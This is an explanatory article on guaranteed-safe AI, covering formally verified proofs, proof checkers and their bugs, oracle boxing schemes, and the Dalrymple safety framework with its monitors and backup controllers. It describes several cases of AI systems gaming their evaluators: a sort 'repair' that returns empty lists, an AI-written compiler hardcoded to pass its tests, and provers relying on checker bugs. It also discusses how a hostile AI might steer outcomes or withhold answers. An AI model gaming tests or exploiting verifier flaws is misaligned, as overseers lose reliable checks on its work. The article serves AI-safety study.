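# Guaranteed-safe AI: formally verified systems for high-stakes search and design problems

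## What it means to prove that a system is safe

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of powerful AI systems without trusting them. People would act on an AI's output, or run the AI at all, only with a mathematical guarantee that the output or the AI meets a stated safety requirement. The proposals mostly concern search and design problems, such as designing a controller that keeps aircraft apart or finding faster cryptographic code.

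An AI may find a design that no human could have found, and then nobody can tell by inspection whether it is safe to use. The design may simply be too long to check by reading. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, mentions Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem, which runs to 13 million lines and would take about five months to read at one line a second without sleep. A design may also contain hidden weaknesses. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) warns that an attacker who corrupts an AI's training data could insert subtle weaknesses into every system the AI touches, and that code review cannot reliably catch weaknesses that are deliberately hidden.

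### Testing and proof

Testing a system means running it on some inputs and checking the outputs. Tests check a program against finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all possible ones, as Lahiri explains in *Intent Formalization* (2026). A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, so testing can cover only a negligible share of them. A proof can cover them all because it reasons about every input at once, much as a line of algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying values of a and b. Formal verification is the practice of producing such proofs about systems.

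The difference matters even for widely used code. TimSort, written in 2002, is the standard sorting routine in Python, Java and Android, and is used on billions of devices. It divides a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and then merges them. To save memory, the program sets aside room for only a few run lengths. This is safe as long as every run is longer than the next two put together, and the program checked the three most recent runs to maintain this rule. In 2013 a group that included de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove TimSort correct and failed. They found that the rule could still be broken further back, in which case the program could run out of room for run lengths and crash. Only after finding this flaw did they know how to build an input that triggers the crash. Their repair checks four runs, and the proof that the repaired version works took more than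 two million inference steps.

AI systems give us more reason to doubt test results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A model may contain a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect, and it may also notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently. The paper grants that testing can still produce numerical estimates. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. However, a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass such a trial about 37 percent of the time. The estimate also holds only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once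 they are used to them.

### The parts of a proof of safety

A proof of safety needs a description of the system, a description of its environment, and a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. In the case of a car's automatic emergency brake, the system is the camera, the software that recognises objects and the controller that applies the brakes. The environment is the road, with assumptions about how other vehicles and pedestrians can move. The specification might be that the car always keeps a certain distance from all of them. A successful proof establishes that the specification holds in every situation the environment description allows. An attempt at proof can also end in a counterexample, which is a sequence of events in which the car gets too close, or it can run out of time.

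When an AI's outputs have wide effects, the description of the environment has to cover those effects, and researchers call such a description a world model. The framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024 combines a world model and a safety specification with a verifier, which establishes that the specification holds in the model. If the verifier can show that an output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands how the AI produced that output.

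The guarantee depends on the model. Binary search, a method for finding an entry in an ordered list, looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. To find the middle, programs commonly computed (low + high) / 2, where low and high are the positions at either end. This is correct for the whole numbers of mathematics, but an ordinary Java integer cannot exceed 2^31 − 1, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. When this happens, on a list of about a billion entries or more, the program looks for an entry at a negative position and crashes. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved such a program correct in a well-known textbook, and had tested it too. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recounts that the error went unnoticed for two decades, and that Bloch's own version was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke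 someone's program. Bentley's reasoning was sound for numbers without an upper limit, but ordinary computer integers have one. Bloch concludes that a program still needs testing even after it has been proved correct.

### A specification for sorting

Writing the specification looks like the easy part. For a sorting program, an obvious specification is that each item in the output must be no greater than the one after it.

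Researchers evaluating GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs automatically, gave it a sorting program with a bug and tests that checked whether the output was in order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the "repaired" program returned an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no items out of order.

Proof would not have helped here, because the empty-list program does meet the requirement that its output be in order for every possible input, and this is easy to prove. A lecture from Northeastern University gives another such program, which returns just the first item of the list. The specification needs another condition, which Sullivan states in *Specifications in Practice*: the output must contain exactly the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If the counts did not have to match, a program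 given the list 3, 1, 3 could return 1, 3, which is in order and includes every value but is missing one of the 3s. With both conditions, the only acceptable output is 1, 3, 3.

Even this does not cover whether the program ever finishes or how much memory it uses. Conversely, a valid proof may cover only these properties. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) proved in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* that the repaired TimSort always finishes and never crashes with an exception. That rules out the bug they had found, but it does not prove that the program sorts. The empty-list program would also satisfy it.

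Experts make the same kind of mistake. Lahiri describes a specification that the AI model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", although the empty list satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include the shared items. An automated check exposed the gap by taking examples with known right answers, altering the answers, and measuring how many of the altered ones the specification rejected. This check helps, but someone has to supply the examples, and in Lahiri's view only the user can finally say whether a specification is right. For some systems it is not obvious who should make that judgment, since, as de Moura observes, a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values as well as logic.

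### Why a small checker can vet a large proof

Finding a proof may take genius, luck or an enormous amount of computing, but checking a formal proof takes none of these. Each step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called a proof checker goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them breaks the rules. The check doesn't depend on trusting the author, so the proof can come from a mathematician or from an AI that nobody trusts. A proof is a kind of certificate, a piece of evidence much easier to check than to find, and many problems besides theorem-proving have answers that are certificates.

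Lean, a programming language in which people also write formal proofs, follows this design. Its core, the kernel, only checks proofs. De Moura, who created Lean, says such a kernel needs a few thousand lines of code, few enough for people to audit completely, and that the AI and other software used to find proofs can remain untrusted. Lean's logic is simple enough for other programmers to write their own checkers, and slides from Lean (2026) make the case for having several, because if two disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Nobody therefore has to read the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, though a person still has to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it is Fermat's.

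Lean's manual treats AI-written proofs that no human has reviewed as possibly malicious, and prescribes a strict procedure for high-risk cases. A person writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, the kernel rechecks every step, and comparator confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file. According to the manual, the user must still trust five things: Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, comparator, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement.

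### The trusted base and residual uncertainty

That list is an example of a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold. For a system in the physical world, the base is larger and includes the checker, the specification, the model of the environment, the hardware and any further assumptions. Residual uncertainty is the chance of harm that remains despite the guarantee, because an assumption may be false or the proof may cover only part of the system.

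Proof checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026 a programmer published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did an out-of-date copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. The disproof was invalid because it relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days. Trail of Bits then found a fault outside the kernel that let Lean 4.33.1 mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Proof checkers are still better than code review, since the Collatz case required two separate bugs and an out-of-date copy of one program. But a capable AI helped to produce the false proof, and guaranteed-safe AI would rely on proof checkers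 to protect against capable AIs.

Bugs can also remain in code that a proof doesn't cover. A team of AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, together with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes running 105 million automated trials against it. The trials found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a bug in an unverified part of the library and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs and that the proof assumed to be correct.

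Some of the remaining uncertainty can be quantified. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps within a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the system should then be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps, that is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand, although the proof is equally valid in both cases. Someone has to justify the value of ε, and the formula does not include the chance that the specification left out something important.

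### Three ways to solve a hard design problem

People usually rely on human experts to solve hard design problems. The experts work from an understanding of the problem, test what they build and review one another's work. Their record is good, but they sometimes miss errors. De Moura gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed through two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users.

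Evolutionary search works without that understanding. A program copies candidate solutions, varies the copies at random, scores them with an evaluator called a fitness function, keeps the best and repeats. In GenProg, for example, a candidate's score is the number of tests it passes, and candidates with higher scores get more offspring.

The method can find solutions that experts miss, but Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which experts would never have accepted the result. An evolved optical system beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A search for controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier produced near-perfect scores almost at once. The controllers applied so much force that the number overflowed in the simulator, which then recorded the force as zero. A search for low-energy arrangements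 of carbon atoms placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they push hard to improve it. Lehman and colleagues describe the same problem in evolutionary search, where raising the score through a loophole is often easier than achieving what the experimenter wanted.

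In most of these cases, a person looked at the result and saw that it was absurd. Experts know many things that nobody thought to write into the evaluator, such as that lenses should fit in a room. This safeguard fails when nobody understands a design well enough to recognise that it is bad.

The remaining way is to have an AI do the search and accept only results that it can prove meet the specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the software version of this "vericoding." A human writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it, and the human needs only a small proof checker. The AI may use any search method, including evolutionary search, because acceptance depends on the proof alone. De Moura mentions a C compiler, written by AI agents, that contains fixed values put there to satisfy its test suite and will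 not work as well on other programs. Such a compiler could not be proved correct for all inputs. "A proof cannot be gamed," de Moura writes, and this is true of gaming the tests, but an AI can still exploit gaps in the specification. The 20-metre lens met its specification, and a proof of this would have been valid. The guarantee covers only the expert knowledge about lenses that is written into the specification.

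## AI that may give only provably correct answers

An AI can exploit a gap in a specification only if more than one output meets that specification. Under some proposals, an AI therefore answers only questions with a single right answer, and a checker must confirm each answer before it is released. The AI can then give the right answer or none, and has very little influence over anything else.

### The provability oracle

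An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI safety ideas, is a dialogue about how far people would have to restrict an oracle to use it without trusting it. Alice thinks an oracle is obviously safer than an AI that acts in the world, but Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm.

Alice first puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that people cannot foresee every strategy open to something much more intelligent than they are. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans. She also limits its answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive. Bob objects that if people ask which of two policies is better, a hostile AI can steer the future through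 its answer. In the end Alice only lets the AI try to prove a theorem that people chose in advance, using the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A proof checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the checker, so nobody ever sees the proof.

Bob agrees that an AI restricted to provably correct answers might work, but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, Bob asks how the answer would protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob speaks for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the mathematics of safe AI. Its researchers almost never knew exactly which theorem they wanted, since most of their work was thinking up theorems. Such an AI would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only a week or a month. If the AI could also suggest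 theorems, it would again have many ways to influence what people build.

The page concludes that people overestimate how much a restriction improves safety, and that an AI restricted enough to be safe often has no obvious use. It recommends saying concretely how people would use such an AI, because the details often show that the plan is either unsafe or not very useful.

### Problems whose answers come with certificates

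Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, helps clarify what such an oracle could do. A yes-or-no problem belongs to a class called NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such problem is whether some route through a given set of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. The route is the certificate, and anyone can check it by adding up the distances.

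A more general example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a set is satisfied. Each condition involves three variables, as in "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible choices, about 1.3 × 10^30, but checking one takes a single pass through the conditions. 3-SAT is "NP-complete", meaning that a computer can efficiently translate every other NP problem into it, including whether a theorem has a formal proof below a given length. A commenter on the Arbital page therefore describes the provability oracle as equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good program for solving such puzzles.

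An untrusted AI is worth consulting only if finding certificates is much harder than checking them. Researchers used to assume that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted this in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The exponent in the algorithm's running time still grows almost as fast as n, so solving large 3-SAT problems this way takes vastly more steps than checking a solution.

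A certificate can support only a "yes" answer. If the checker outputs 0, the theorem may have no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or declined to give it.

### Why a unique answer matters

People often want to see the certificate itself, such as a route or a design, but showing it lets the AI choose which valid answer they see. If 1,024 (2^10) answers would pass the check, the AI can choose 10 bits of what people receive.

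In *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, Halberstadt proposes asking an AI only questions that have exactly one right answer and for which people can tell whether the AI is lying. The aim is to stop the AI from choosing a harmful output from the permitted ones, such as a program that provably sorts a list but also does damage. It can make such a choice only if it has "slack", meaning more than one acceptable answer. An AI might also break out of its computer through a flaw in the software or hardware, which Halberstadt regards as an extremely hard but familiar problem of security engineering.

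Finding the prime factors of a number has only one correct answer, apart from the order of the factors. For example, the only primes that multiply to 8,633 are 89 and 97. Finding them takes some searching, but checking them takes one multiplication and a test that both are prime. If people also ask for the smaller factor first, the AI cannot choose the order.

Halberstadt's version of the provability oracle can output "proved", "disproved" or "gave up". If the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a proof and a disproof, so the AI can choose only whether to answer. To limit that choice, people would shut the AI down if it gave up more than 1 percent of the time. Halberstadt concedes that this oracle is far too inefficient, because each run of a superhuman AI yields at most one bit.

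Halberstadt would prefer an AI that solves FNP problems, which are like NP problems except that they ask for the certificate itself. Ideally, people would translate every question into a single FNP problem that always has a unique answer, but Halberstadt knows of none that is general enough. The fallback is to scramble each question at random so that the AI cannot tell how its answer will affect the world. Halberstadt illustrates this with the task of matching two networks point for point so that their links correspond, and treats the task as general enough to express every FNP problem. This appears to be a mistake, because the task as defined is graph isomorphism, which nobody has shown to be that general.

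The disguise could also fail. Halberstadt concedes that a very capable AI might work out what a question is about, and a commenter argues that scrambling achieves little if the AI already knows enough about the world. Another commenter doubts that security can be treated separately, because the AI's own hardware is part of the world that its answers affect. Halberstadt also grants that nobody has shown such an AI is possible, and that it would probably be much less efficient than other kinds, which would make it impractical while developers are racing one another.

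### Interactive proofs

In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, Fischer instead uses interactive proofs to get unique answers. In such a proof, a powerful, untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier that has limited computing power but can make random choices.

Suppose the prover claims that two drinks taste different, and the verifier cannot taste any difference. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose a drink, pours it and asks the prover which it is, then repeats the test. If the drinks taste the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A prover that keeps answering correctly therefore convinces the verifier of a difference that the verifier could not detect alone. The verifier can never be completely certain, but each further round halves the chance that a false claim would pass.

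Fischer notes that without randomness, interaction lets the verifier confirm only what certificates could already confirm. A verifier that can also use randomness can confirm the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This theorem is written IP = PSPACE. The class includes perfect play in many games, once they are generalised to boards of any size. A claim that White can force a win has no obvious short certificate, because it has to cover every possible reply by Black, White's answer to each, and so on.

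In Fischer's scheme the AI is the prover, it communicates only with the verifier, and only the verifier's conclusion gets out. People can still obtain a whole design by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Many designs may meet a specification, but the AI can't choose among them, because the questions pick out the shortest one and, if several are equally short, the first of those in dictionary order. People ask whether there is a design shorter than a given length until they find the minimum, then whether there is one of that length that begins with 0, and so on for each bit. A design of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 such questions, plus a few to find the length. A certificate confirms each "yes", but for a "no" the AI has to prove interactively that no such design exists.

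Fischer concedes several weaknesses. IP = PSPACE describes which problems have answers a verifier can confirm, but an AI may not be able to solve those problems. Even if it can, nobody knows how much extra work it would need to convince the verifier. The known proof of the theorem shows only that the prover needs no more than a polynomial amount of memory, and a computation within that limit could still take impractically long.

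The AI can also still choose whether and when to answer. Fischer calls the choice of whether to answer a "potentially fatal obstacle". Releasing every result at a fixed time would remove the AI's control over timing, provided the sandbox leaves no other loophole. People could limit the effect of withheld answers by committing in advance to a list of questions, or by no longer using an AI they suspect of withholding answers. But they can't reliably tell whether an AI is doing so unless they know how hard each question is.

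### Is a safe oracle useless?

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests that people could ask for mathematical proofs and for software and hardware that meet a specification. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives twenty uses, including a quantum-resistant encryption scheme, better AI chips, a proof of the Collatz conjecture and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest".

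That list assumes an oracle that turns an informal question into a formal one by itself and then writes a readable summary of the proof. With these abilities, the AI regains much of the freedom that Alice had taken away. Commenters objected that most of the items have no formal statement for a theorem prover to work on, and that producing one would take much more than skill at proving theorems. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmless chatbot. The list's writer replied that the list was never meant to be practical, and estimated that two or three of its twenty items were.

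Bob's objection is therefore strongest where people cannot say precisely what they want. In mathematics they often can, and in 2026 AI systems solved some of the field's most famous open problems.

### What proof checkers confirmed in 2026

Formal proofs used to be laborious to write. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was roughly 500,000 lines long. Anthropic's AI produced the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

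These results test whether a proof checker can make untrusted work usable, and how much work it leaves for people. They don't test whether Alice's restrictions would contain a hostile AI, because the developers published the proofs, usually along with a paper for people to read, instead of limiting each AI's output to one bit.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a smooth flow driven by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is called "blowup". According to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents searched for 88 hours, and formal verification took another 17. Lean confirmed that the proof establishes the formal theorem. People had chosen the problem, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)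 describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. People also have to notice exactly which theorem the proof establishes, because blowup with no outside force is a different statement that needed its own proof.

In November, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of such a shape is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from one corner to another. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* explains that Hirsch originally asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions. A cube, with six faces and three dimensions, fits this rule because its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that breaks the rule, with a diameter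 of 1.05(n − d). Researchers then asked whether the diameter always stays below some polynomial in n and d.

To disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the AI had to describe an infinite family of shapes and prove that their diameters outgrow every polynomial. A single shape would not have been enough, because some polynomial is always large enough to bound its diameter. Lean checked the proof. The human contribution is harder to assess. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much researchers guided it.

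A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions, and an operator is a rule that moves its points. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. On December 2, Anthropic published a counterexample constructed by its model Claude.

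*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) illustrates the work that remains after an AI has finished. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files in isolation and ran three proof checkers on it. They traced the 55,855 definitions and theorems the result depends on, and found no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. To test the checking itself, they withheld one of these axioms, and the checker nanoda rejected the proof as expected.

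The auditors also checked the formal statement in detail. They confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. A theorem about Banach spaces, a broader class, would not have been new, because Per Enflo and Charles Read had found such operators there in the 1980s. The auditors also confirmed that the theorem requires the subspaces to be closed, and proved that the statement would be false without this requirement. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote an explanation of it for human readers.

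In 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville had separately claimed to prove the opposite, that every such operator has an invariant subspace. The formal proof contradicts both papers, and nobody had to find their errors first.

An AI has proved Alice's own example, the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean, written with Claude over about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude did most of the work near the end. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said that nobody understands it, but that he had never had as much confidence in any other proof. Alice had asked specifically about a proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms. Hales explains that Lean's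 logic corresponds to a somewhat stronger system, which adds the axiom of choice and axioms about extremely large infinite sets.

Part of Bob's forecast has come true, as some fields of mathematics have advanced rapidly. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that, if the proofs hold up, theoretical computer science progressed more in one day than in the previous three decades. Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it. It gave up on the rest, so Halberstadt's rule, which lets an AI give up on at most 1 percent of questions, would have required OpenAI to shut it down. That limit makes sense for questions people know an AI can answer, but they rarely know this about open problems.

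### Checking that the theorem is the right one

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025), Rute warned that Lean's users had no clear standard for accepting a formal proof of an important open problem, especially one written by an AI. Rute wanted trusted files stating the famous problems, so that everyone could see whether a proof addressed the right problem. In the discussion that followed, Timothy Chow pointed out that this is much easier for a well-known conjecture than for an obscure theorem in a paper. Boris Alexeev thought that statements wrongly translated into Lean were the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

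Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about an AI-written proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them as whether the formal theorem matches the author's description of it, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second checker agrees. Artificial Wasteland applied the same questions to its own website, which has 26 formal proofs. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove.

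Buzzard gives an example of how easily a statement can go wrong. In a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous because the theorem can still be proved, as with the sorting program that returns an empty list.

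Even reading the statement may be a large task. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI could prove it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much easier to trust, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a reviewed definition of it before the proof existed.

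OpenAI's October release was more uneven. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader could easily have assumed it did. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts for errors within a day. None of those three had Lean code.

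Mathematicians who build these libraries want people to review the definitions before building more proofs on them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

### Checking the checkers

In July 2026, two checkers accepted a false Collatz proof, which raised doubts about relying on several checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. This is a fair criticism of the record so far, although an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. Checkers can also share bugs. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same flaw as the official kernel because, as de Moura explains, its developer had carried over that part of the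 kernel's design. Lean4lean was one of the three checkers used in the invariant subspace audit, so the three checks were not fully independent.

Lean's developers have responded with checkers that are themselves proved correct. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory, so con-leche should never accept a contradiction. This assumes that the set theory is consistent and that the compiler and runtime work correctly. To guard against compiler and runtime faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. The consistency proof was checked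 by the official Lean kernel, so con-leche's guarantee still depends partly on the kernel it is meant to back up.

Con-leche is also a modest reply to Bob. People knew exactly which theorem they wanted, it mattered for safety, and an AI proved it.

It is less clear how hard AIs will try to fool checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the danger theoretical so far, and has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. An AI can still exploit a bug without intending to deceive. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recalls that some proofs in the 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI trained to write Lean proofs, were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. Listing the axioms those proofs used would have revealed the problem.

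### Correct answers that do harm

Even a perfect checker and the right theorem guarantee only that an answer is correct. Fischer grants that a design may be unsafe even if the AI had no say in choosing it, because the specification may have gaps. Some answers are dangerous because they are correct. Fischer lists finding weaknesses in software and breaking encryption among the things an oracle could clearly do. The prime factors of a large number meet both of Halberstadt's conditions, since they are unique and easy to check, but a widely used form of encryption is secure only as long as nobody can find them.

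## The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The checker in a provability oracle only compares a proof with a theorem, so it cannot assess whether a correct answer will do harm once people use it. The framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in May 2024 is meant to cover these consequences too. A verifier uses a mathematical model of the world to establish what an AI's output could lead to, and releases the output only if those outcomes meet a safety specification.

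The position paper has 17 authors. Four of them, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple, had been working on separate plans and realised how similar these were at the 2023 Bletchley summit, an international meeting on AI safety in Britain. They want developers of powerful AI to have to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. One precedent they cite is bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

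### What counts as a guarantee

The paper's definition sets a condition for each component. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof that a violation is impossible, or an upper limit on its probability.

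Without a world model, people can verify only how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs. Suppose an AI sets the output of a power station. A rule that it must never request more than 500 megawatts concerns only the number it sends, so a short proof might be enough to show that the AI follows the rule. A rule that no transmission line may overheat concerns what happens afterwards, so the proof needs a world model that describes the lines, the weather and the demand for electricity.

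A safety specification also differs from the goals developers usually give an AI, which reward it for getting more of something without limit. Dalrymple and colleagues require that an AI be able to satisfy the specification completely, after which it gains nothing by optimizing further.

In this design the AI can act on the world only through outputs that the verifier has approved. Older proposals for "boxing" an AI, like Alice's chamber on the Moon, restrict the channels through which it can communicate. Here the channel can be wide, but the verifier restricts which outputs pass through it. This makes the AI far more useful than one that releases a single bit, but it brings back the slack that worried Halberstadt, since many plans may meet the specification and the AI chooses among them.

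Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, addresses this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI could be required to prove that its solution is the only one, so that it can choose only whether to answer. Where that is too demanding, people could instead limit how much information the AI's choice can carry. The 2024 definition doesn't require either measure.

People can set a time limit on the verifier's approval, after which the AI must pass verification again or hand over control. While the AI runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicted and disables the AI if the two diverge. Switching off the software that drives a moving car would be dangerous, so such a system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

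Ammann describes an arrangement of this kind called the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simple baseline controller serves as a backup. The verifier only has to check that the baseline controller could still recover a couple of steps ahead, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. In a car, the AI might choose the route and speed, while the baseline controller can only stop the car. If the AI's next moves would leave the car unable to stop in time, the baseline controller takes over before that happens. This makes the proof much shorter, although someone still has to prove that the baseline controller can stop the car from every state that counts as recoverable.

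### The agendas it joined, and the "only path"

The framework gives a common name to several existing research agendas. Christian Szegedy's autoformalisation would have AI translate the mathematical literature into formal statements and proofs, and learn to prove theorems in the process. Bengio's Cautious Scientist AI would learn a whole range of theories that fit the data, so that it could estimate its own uncertainty. Russell's "provably beneficial" AI would have to learn human preferences from people themselves. Jeannette Wing's Trustworthy AI and the Verified AI of Sanjit Seshia and colleagues would extend established formal verification methods to machine learning. Dalrymple's own agenda, Safeguarded AI, has become a British research programme.

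*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out the most ambitious agenda on the list, which its subtitle calls "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at every kind of task. The agenda builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will meet certain specifications. It adds "provably compliant hardware", which checks the proof and does not run anything without one. "Provable contracts" would similarly govern machines such as drones and robots by making the hardware check a formal rule before each action.

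They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory, and spreads the virus with drones. Their scheme would block the attack at every stage. The design software would release only designs that were provably safe for humans, the chips in the data centre would not run uncertified AI, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

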